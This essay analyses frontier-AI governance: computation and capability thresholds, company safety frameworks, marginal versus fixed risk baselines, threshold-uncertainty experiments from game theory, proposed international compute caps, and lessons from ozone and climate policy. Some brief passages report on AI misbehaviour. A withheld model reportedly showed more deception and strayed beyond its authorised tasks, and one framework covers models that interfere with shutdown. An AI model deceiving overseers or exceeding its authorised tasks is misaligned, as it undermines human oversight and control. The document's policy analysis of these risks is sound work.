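Like Koessler and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues still recommend a computation threshold as a first filter, but they also want governments to be able to change the measure as well as the number. SB 53 partly provides for this. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed number by counting as frontier any system no more than a year behind the best. That definition can't go out of date, but a company can't be sure whether it is covered until it knows what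 its rivals have built.

A crude threshold is easier to defend when it triggers only a light duty. If California's law wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer writes some unnecessary reports, whereas a ban with the same threshold would make the developer give up the model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because it makes companies disclose information that later laws can use. The American Enterprise Institute calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments support collecting evidence now, but neither gives a reason to think that 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is the right threshold for a ban.

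### Testing for dangerous abilities

Capability thresholds are tied more directly to the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how a good one would work. The company pairs a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of weapons knowledge, with a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests that its filters block. If a model reaches the danger score, the safeguards must meet their standard. If they can't, the company pauses development or release.

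Anthropic's policy on biological weapons, for example, sets two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. The policy then calls for filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, which could do far more damage, and calls for stronger precautions.

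In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for the lower threshold. It had not established that the model had crossed that threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out. This uncertainty comes from how the tests work. Testers begin with cheap tests, such as written questions about laboratory methods. If a model fails questions any competent biologist could answer, it is unlikely to be much use to a would-be terrorist, and testers can stop. Once models pass, these tests lose most of their value, because a good exam result doesn't prove that a novice with the model's help could do the practical work. Proving that would take people, a laboratory and several months. Anthropic chose to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, which cost it some money and annoyed some users but didn't stop the release.

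Hong and colleagues (2026) eventually ran the slower kind of test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus, without making anything dangerous. About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

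People who think companies exaggerate the danger can fairly cite this result, because it is the most direct evidence available and shows no clear benefit from AI where written tests had suggested one. But those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had doubled the true success rate, a trial of this size would still have missed the effect about 70 percent of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI changed the success rate by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

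The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and companies had released stronger models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A trial like this can show whether last year's threshold was sensible, but it is too slow to help decide whether to release a model next month.

In its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept to its cautious approach and treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that capability tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt applies more to the next model than to Mythos 5.2. A capability threshold gives useful warning only if testers notice a model approaching it, because a company that first detects a novel-weapons ability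 in a finished model already has a model that others may want to steal.

A company that assumes its model has crossed the lower threshold can add filters and carry on. At the higher threshold the safeguards are more demanding, and a company that made the same assumption might have to hold back its best product. This gives it more incentive to conclude that the model has not crossed the higher threshold. There is no evidence that this incentive influenced the verdict on Mythos 5.2, but it is a reason to want outsiders to check such verdicts. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. In January 2026 they considered the top two not yet feasible, including the level at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

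### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores can't be explained by unattainable criteria alone. The scores cover what companies wrote rather than what they did, involve some personal judgement, and predate the 2026 revisions.

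Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, which is the most revealing result for a government. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most promised only to "consider" major steps such as a pause, often without naming who would decide. Most also scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified dangers, and a framework with a precise threshold for biological weapons gives no protection against a danger it doesn't list.

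The main frameworks have changed a good deal since then, or shortly before:

- In April 2025 OpenAI cut its scale to two levels, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as one of its severe risks. It also said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its policy to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down.
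- In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and undertook to publish regular reports on risk.

Google's changes widened its list of dangers. Anthropic replaced a firm promise with more disclosure, and OpenAI made part of its policy depend on competitors. There are respectable reasons for each change. A company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead, and a promise that its managers no longer intend to keep is worth little. But Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments that had been weakened without clear justification, and they warn that outsiders often can't tell an honest correction from a retreat. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a reason for any material change, but it doesn't require the reason to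 be a good one.

Companies sometimes hold a model back. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. It reportedly showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. No law forced OpenAI to give up the release of this flagship product, which counts against the view that companies will release whatever they build.

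The case has limits as a model for regulation. The problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior, whereas most capability thresholds cover weapons abilities. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A competitor with lower standards could have released a similar model in October, and in most of the United States no law would have prevented it.

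*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with many Chinese contributors, calls for capability thresholds to be set before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for people to keep the option to take over, restore an earlier version or shut the system down. Its definition of frontier AI includes no computation figure. International agreement on capability thresholds would be worth having, but someone would still need to choose the tests and the passing score.

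### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

Many companies consider only a model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. If a chatbot gives instructions that anyone can find in a library, withholding the chatbot would protect nobody, so its marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the instructions are.

This is a reasonable question for a single company to ask, but the answer depends on what it counts as already existing. Imagine that without AI the chance of a certain catastrophic attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. Each new model raises the chance by 10 percent compared with the best model already on the market, and every company regards 10 percent as negligible. After *n* releases the yearly chance is

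$$R_n = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1.1^{\,n}$$

If a risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and each release raises it by 10 percent, it reaches 2.6 in 10,000 after ten releases and almost 1 in 1,000 after 24, even though no company approved an increase of more than 10 percent. Stelling and colleagues found several companies measuring risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could let standards slip across the industry. OpenAI's clause about rivals without comparable safeguards poses the same danger, although the company says it would first check that adjusting its requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

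A fixed baseline solves this arithmetic problem. The trial with novices used one by comparing AI users with people who had only the internet. SB 53 also partly fixes the baseline, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available from "a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, any source other than a general-purpose AI). A developer can therefore argue that a textbook already contains the information its model gives, but not that a rival's chatbot already provides it.

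A company has some reason to object to a fixed baseline, because it can't undo what its competitors have released. If they have already raised the risk tenfold, one more similar model may change little, and the company would lose a great deal by not releasing it. A government, however, can limit all the companies within its borders at once, so it can reasonably consider the total risk. Marginal risk is therefore a better guide to what one company should do than to what a whole industry should be allowed to do.

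### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Aviation and nuclear power limit the total directly. The American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, which Koessler and colleagues cite among their examples, sounds like a figure that somebody plucked from the air. In fact its authors worked it out from the accident record. European guidance on aircraft certification explains the reasoning. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The authors wanted new aircraft to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each destroy it. The allowance for each failure is then

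$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight-hour}$$

According to the guidance, the figure of 100 was arbitrary. The other two figures came from experience. No manufacturer can test a billion hours of flight, so aircraft engineers, like nuclear engineers, estimate the failure rate of the whole from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and either can keep the aircraft flying, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

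Nuclear regulators have a shorter record, and it is less reassuring. American regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year. The world's commercial reactors have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, during which five cores have melted or been destroyed: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 in 4,000 a year, five times the study's estimate. The comparison is rough, because the reactors differed greatly and a single tsunami caused all three losses at Fukushima. Still, the industry survived these accidents and could use them to correct its estimates, which had been too optimistic.

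Regulators can also set limits for accidents of a particular size. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed treating the risk from a single industrial site as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses nearly the same number of victims, but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". The legislature left companies to decide what probability is acceptable.

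Several groups want companies to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. In 2025, Siméon Campos and others proposed a method in which companies start with a stated acceptable-risk level and work from it to capability thresholds and safeguards, with a margin for surprises. Koessler and colleagues prefer this order, and Stelling and colleagues use the method as their yardstick. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, companies are supposed to decide in advance what makes a serious risk acceptable, and not to proceed with a model that fails that test. But they can define the acceptable level in terms of capabilities, so they can comply without stating a probability.

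A limit for the whole industry would have to work something like the aviation one. Suppose a government decided to accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that AI would cause a disaster of a certain size, and companies had 20 frontier models in use. If the risks simply add up, each model could have

$$\frac{10^{-5}}{20} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

or one chance in 2 million a year. If the number of models doubled, the allowance for each would halve. This is the reverse of marginal risk, under which every new model makes the next one easier to justify.

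Choosing the 1 in 100,000 is a political decision that a parliament could make quickly, but showing that a model stays below one in 2 million is harder, because AI has neither aviation's record of failures nor parts that fail independently. A stated limit would still have some use. Stelling and colleagues argue that without one, a company reveals how much risk it accepts only through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily challenge an unwritten number. A stated limit would also make it obvious when a company relaxed it.

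It is harder to decide what should happen when nobody can tell whether a model meets the limit. In nuclear power, the operator must show that a plant is safe before running it. If a government applied that rule to frontier AI today, probably no company could prove that its strongest model met a strict limit, so the rule would work much like a ban. People who think the developer should carry the burden of proof would accept that outcome, but those who place the burden on the government would see it as a ban based on a number that the regulator can't calculate either.

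## How an unknown threshold weakens international agreements

A national limit leaves companies in other countries free to carry on, so many people who want to slow AI development want an international agreement. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support one. They said that competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by breaking an agreement even when everyone else keeps it, whereas in a coordination game it would rather keep the agreement as long as the others do. Which of the two governments face can depend on whether they know where the danger begins.

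### Two games

In game theory, a game is any situation in which people's results depend on one another's choices. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Suppose each gets one year in prison if both stay silent, and five years if both talk. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and serve five years instead of one. Promising each other to stay silent doesn't help, because each would still do better by breaking the promise.

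In one coordination game, two hunters can catch a deer together, but either can catch only a rabbit alone. Half a deer is better than a rabbit, so each should hunt deer if they expect the other to do the same, and hunt rabbits otherwise. Hunting deer together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by being the only one to change. A promise can give the hunters the reassurance they need, because neither has a reason to break it.

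Cutting pollution is usually a prisoner's dilemma, since each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with the world. A known danger threshold can change that. If the other countries are cutting just enough that one country's share decides whether there is a disaster, that country brings the disaster on itself by shirking.

### The threshold experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. The students played a game for real money in groups of ten, and the instructions did not mention the climate. Each player started with €31 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever had bought it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying,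 the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

In one version, a coordination game, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If all ten players gave 15 chips, each spent €6, got €7.50 back from the pool and finished with €32.50. A player who gave nothing while the others gave 15 would save €6 but cause the disaster and finish with €22.75, so cheating cost €9.75. But no player could reach the threshold alone, so a player who expected the others to give nothing should do the same, and everyone would finish with €16.

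In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had bought. Within that range, each extra chip made disaster one percentage point less likely. Its value to the person who bought it was

$$0.01 \times €15 + €0.05 = €0.20$$

and its value to the whole group was ten times that, or €2. A dear chip cost €1, so the group gained from it but the buyer lost 80 cents. The group did best if everyone bought all 20 chips, which left each player with €30. But a player who then held back the ten dear chips would be €8 better off on average, while each of the others would be €2 worse off. If everyone reasoned this way, the pool could hold at most the 100 cheap chips, which was too few to give any protection. Below 100, even a cheap chip cost its buyer twice what it returned. The game had become a prisoner's dilemma in which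 purely selfish players would give nothing.

Two further versions made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. Ten groups played each version:

| What the players did not know | Average target proposed | Average chips given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing was uncertain | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided disaster |
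| The threshold | 166 | 77 | Disaster certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for the other |
| Both | 167 | 80 | Disaster certain for 7 groups, 80% to 91% likely for the other 3 |

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided disaster. None of the 20 groups that did not know it avoided disaster. It was certain for 16 of them and at least 80 percent likely for the other four, and the spin of the wheel brought disaster to those four as well. The groups that did not know the threshold contributed fewer than 80 chips on average, which was below even the lowest possible threshold, although they had proposed higher targets than the groups that succeeded.

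Pledges also became less reliable. When players knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least as much as they had pledged, but 82 percent gave less than they had pledged when only the threshold was uncertain. Many explained afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to give, and that a target below 200 seemed more believable than the safe target.

The players were not purely selfish. When only the threshold was uncertain, 36 percent gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply, and 30 percent gave nothing. Governments that accept reporting rules for AI but not binding limits are acting like the players who gave ten chips, though they may have other reasons.

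Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference in the experiment, but disaster was always bad enough to be worth avoiding. The smallest possible loss was €10, while a player who gave nothing saved only €5.25 after allowing for the smaller payment from the pool. In the dispute over AI, some people expect extinction and others expect no catastrophe at all. The experiment did not test whether groups can cooperate despite such wide disagreement.

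### How much uncertainty cooperation survives

Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran the game with 500 students and ranges of different widths. Let R be the width of the range, X the loss from disaster, c the price of a dear chip and b what the buyer gets back from the pool. One more chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/R. Giving it is worthwhile, provided the others do their share, if X/R is at least c − b, or

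$$R \le \frac{X}{c-b} = \frac{15}{1-0.05} \approx 15.8 \text{ chips}$$

The model therefore predicts cooperation when the range is narrower than about 16 chips and failure when it is wider. The students behaved much as predicted:

| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 0 | 8 avoided disaster |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 avoided it for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
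| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None avoided it for certain, and 1 had a 7% chance |

A little uncertainty about the threshold did limited damage to cooperation, but slightly more destroyed it. Research that narrowed the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips wide to 20 would not have helped these groups at all, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better science will gradually make an agreement easier.

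The formula also implies that cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If players had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the model predicts that they could have cooperated even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Human extinction is a far greater loss relative to the cost of prevention, so in theory it could deter countries even if the danger threshold were very uncertain. But a government that sees only a 1 in 10 chance that a danger threshold exists at all would count only a tenth of that loss, and could tolerate only a tenth as much uncertainty. No experiment can reproduce stakes as large as extinction, so this part of the theory is untested.

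Countries also negotiate repeatedly and learn from each round, whereas the Magdeburg groups made one decision. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore tested 240 people in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player began with $40 and put $0, $2 or $4 into a fund each round. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

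| What groups knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to between $84 and $156 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to between $108 and $132 | 61% |

An unknown threshold was still a serious handicap, but it did less damage than in Magdeburg. Repeated rounds may have helped, because players could see who was keeping their promises. The design also made some success easier because the threshold could be as low as $0. Every dollar therefore reduced the risk a little, whereas the first 100 chips in Magdeburg didn't reduce it at all.

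The vaguer warning didn't help, but the more precise one raised contributions. The chance of success rose from 42 to 61 percent, though with only ten groups in each version, this increase was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the more precise warning reached $132, the amount that would certainly have kept them safe. Reaching it would have cost each player $22, just $2 more than an equal share of the expected threshold.

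Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that groups facing an uncertain threshold contribute more than groups with no threshold at all. A vague warning about AI may therefore lead to some precautions, although probably not enough. Participants who received the precise warning in their experiment knew the threshold to within 10 percent either way, whereas nobody can locate the danger threshold for AI to within a factor of ten.

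### Whether the results carry over to AI

Several researchers have asked which game the AI race resembles. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, model two countries that can each develop AGI carefully or rush. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If one rushes, the careful country's chance falls to x, but both countries suffer an expected harm c. With A as the value of finishing first and B as the value of finishing second, rushing against a careful rival pays if

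$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a careful country has a 20 percent chance of beating a rushing one. Rushing against a careful country then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the expected harm is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 24, they are in a coordination game, and each would rather be careful if the other is.

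*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay from 2026, reaches a similar result for superintelligence. Let W be the value of winning safely and D the harm of a catastrophe. If the rival holds back, a country should hold back too when the chance of catastrophe exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{W}{W + D}$$

A 10 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to cancel the expected benefit of winning if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

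*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Consider two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. Under the paper's formulas, each state would match a rival's pause if it considered catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and would pause even while the rival raced if it considered catastrophe about nine times as bad. Between those values, the states are in a coordination game whose outcome depends on trust. Readers can check the algebra, though two of the contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which favours such a pause.

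All these models assume that countries know which activity is dangerous. In the RAND model, rushing by either country triggers the harm, while careful development does not. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a race carries a 15 percent risk and a pause carries none. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a threshold that rises as safety research advances. Two competing companies race if the risk beyond the threshold is low, but hold back in their own interest if it is high enough. Both companies can see exactly where the threshold is. The Magdeburg experiments suggest that cooperation could collapse if they were unsure exactly where it was, but none of these models tests that.

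AI also differs from the experiments in having few leading players, mainly the United States and China, which makes bargaining and mutual monitoring easier. But Barrett and Dannenberg's formula doesn't include the number of players, so having only two does not by itself remove the temptation to cheat. More players may also emerge soon. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American-Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

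In the experiments, contributions added up, so generous players could partly make up for stingy ones. The danger from AI depends much more on the most advanced system, so one country that builds it can undo everyone else's restraint. A country that is behind also adds little danger by catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's account of mutual restraint, a company that has fallen behind always races until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people seem to behave similarly.

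The gains from going ahead are also much larger. A student who cheated in Magdeburg kept a few euros, but a country that broke an AI agreement might gain military dominance over those that kept it. Money adds to the pressure, because roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who considers any arms control around superintelligence very unstable because a country could easily break out of it. Another critic, Hunter Ash, argues that a country can hold nuclear weapons in reserve to deter an attack, but that retaliation would come too late if a rival secretly built a superintelligence and controlled it.

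The essay replies that fear of losing doesn't make cheating attractive to a country that is confident its rival will comply. This is correct within the essay's model, but it means that whether a country complies depends on that confidence. The more a country would lose if its rival cheated, the more proof it will want that its rival will comply.

Proof is hard to get because an AI company can keep its best system secret for months, whereas the students saw what everyone had contributed once the game was over. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a company can hide its progress, the harder it is to sustain restraint, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. According to Fortune (2026), the petition says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow frontier AI development.

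### Agreements that don't need a known threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend writing treaties so that countries gain by taking part, whatever they believe about the threshold. One way is to penalise outsiders. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that don't join. If a country would lose more from those restrictions than it would gain by staying out, it is better off joining, as long as enough others do.

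The Magdeburg game shows why this can work. When everyone else gave 20 chips, a player gained €8 by holding back the expensive ones. A fine of more than €8 for giving fewer than 20 would have removed that gain. Nobody would have needed to know the danger threshold, because people would have chosen both the target and the fine.

Cutting off the supply of advanced computer chips could serve as a similar penalty for AI. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement whose members would deny outsiders AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and use sanctions and visa bans where necessary. These measures could deter a small or medium-sized country. They would be less likely to deter the United States or China, which could withstand more economic harm and retaliate. A government that expects superintelligence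 to bring lasting military dominance may also accept almost any loss of trade to get it.

Another way is to agree on a technical standard that becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a treaty that uses such standards to limit the oil that tankers release into the sea. An AI standard might require chips that let their owners prove what they are using them for. If member countries bought AI services only from data centres with such chips, each new member would give companies everywhere more reason to adopt the standard. This would work much better for commercial AI than for a secret government project, which doesn't need foreign customers.

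Other proposals draw a line far below any level at which they expect danger. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offer a more detailed version led by the United States and China:

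| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the threshold for the main duties in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's threshold. Members would have to place any group of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility that inspectors monitor. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by following supply chains, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They chose a low threshold because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

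A low cap gives countries something definite to check, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to comply. In both sets of experiments, players could see which contribution was certain to be safe, and most groups still fell short of it. A country that crossed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would know it was probably nowhere near disaster, so fear of disaster would do little to deter it. The cap therefore needs penalties. Scher and colleagues provide for these, and would allow countries to go beyond sanctions and disrupt a dangerous project.

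Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap, just as they weaken the thresholds in current laws. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would within five years take too little to require even approval. This is why their agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and such a ban is also much harder to verify than a limit on chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and propose checking on them mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

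### Whether a low cap forbids too much

The obvious objection to such a cap is that it would ban much harmless AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the limit, and people have used it widely without a catastrophe. A company that trained a similar model for hospitals or schools would break international law. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute argued an American moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". An agreement that bound China would address the last complaint but not the first two.

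Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that their plan would sacrifice useful abilities, give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create powers that governments could abuse. They reply that people could keep using existing models, that developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and that members could change the limits later. Above all, they argue that setting the cap too high is the worse mistake, because people may not survive to correct it, while a cap set too low loses the world some benefits until somebody raises it.

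That reply is strong if the chance of catastrophe is near their example of 10 percent and a later government could loosen the limits. It is much weaker for someone who puts the chance at one in a million, because the halt might last decades and people would miss out on better medicines and higher incomes throughout. Waiting also has a drawback, since Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, a cap on training is no longer enough and governments must also control how people run it.

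The height of the cap also affects whether countries would keep to it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, cooperation breaks down at a lower level of uncertainty when countries must give up more to cooperate. A very low cap is safest if everyone obeys it, but each country then gives up more and has more to gain by cheating. A somewhat higher cap that countries would obey might protect them better, but only if it was still below the danger threshold, and nobody could assure negotiators that it was.

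## Whether scientists must agree before politicians act

Negotiators would normally ask scientists for that assurance, but scientists disagree about advanced AI. The common view is that they must agree before governments set limits. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, expressed this view in a comment on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*: "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand."

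Scientists may agree on whether a danger exists, how large it is, or what would reduce it, without agreeing on all three. Doctors may agree that a patient has a tumour and that surgery would remove it, but disagree about how fast it is growing. The patient can still sensibly choose the operation, especially if it is cheap and safe. The histories of ozone depletion and climate change show how much each kind of agreement has mattered to governments.

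### Ozone: limits before a full explanation

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone caused by them.

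Scientists kept changing their estimates of how much ozone would be lost. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 percent in 1976, 16.5 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. American, British, European and UN bodies also published conflicting assessments. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

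Two months later, British researchers reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists proposed rival explanations. Susan Solomon and colleagues suggested in 1986 that chlorine from CFCs was reacting on the surfaces of icy clouds. Others blamed shifting air currents or the solar cycle.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying into the Antarctic ozone hole to find out which explanation for it was right. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Two weeks later the aircraft team announced its first results, which pointed strongly to chlorine. An international panel confirmed in March 1988 that CFCs were the main cause, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out.

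Governments therefore accepted binding limits on CFCs before scientists had settled the size of the danger or explained the Antarctic ozone hole. But by 1987 most atmospheric scientists accepted the basic chemistry, and a joint assessment led by NASA had replaced many of the competing ones. Nobody doubted that making fewer CFCs would put less chlorine into the air. The case therefore doesn't show that governments will accept costly limits while experts still dispute whether the danger is real, as they do with loss of control over AI.

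### Climate: agreement without strong limits

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science of global warming. In 2001 it said there was a more than 66 percent chance that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the recent warming. It raised its confidence in the human role to over 90 percent in 2007 and over 95 percent in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Meanwhile, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 37 billion in 2021.

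Governments have adopted some limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for industrial countries. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it and later withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The European Union has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, so scientific agreement has had some effect, but it hasn't been enough to produce strong limits worldwide.

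Several other differences between the cases help to explain the result:

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Du Pont, the largest CFC maker, said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years | Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and clean power was expensive until the 2010s |
| Cost | American officials estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs more than a hundredfold | Deep cuts affected whole economies, and much of the benefit went to other countries and later generations |
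| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Nearly every business and household burns fuel or uses power made from it |
| Harm that people could picture | Skin cancer, and satellite images of the hole | Gradual warming, which was hard to tie to a particular storm or drought |

All of these made ozone the easier problem, as did the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties, so we can't tell from two cases which mattered most. The American spray-can ban suggests that substitutes mattered a lot. It came nearly a decade before the treaty, when the evidence was weaker, but people could easily switch to pumps and roll-ons.

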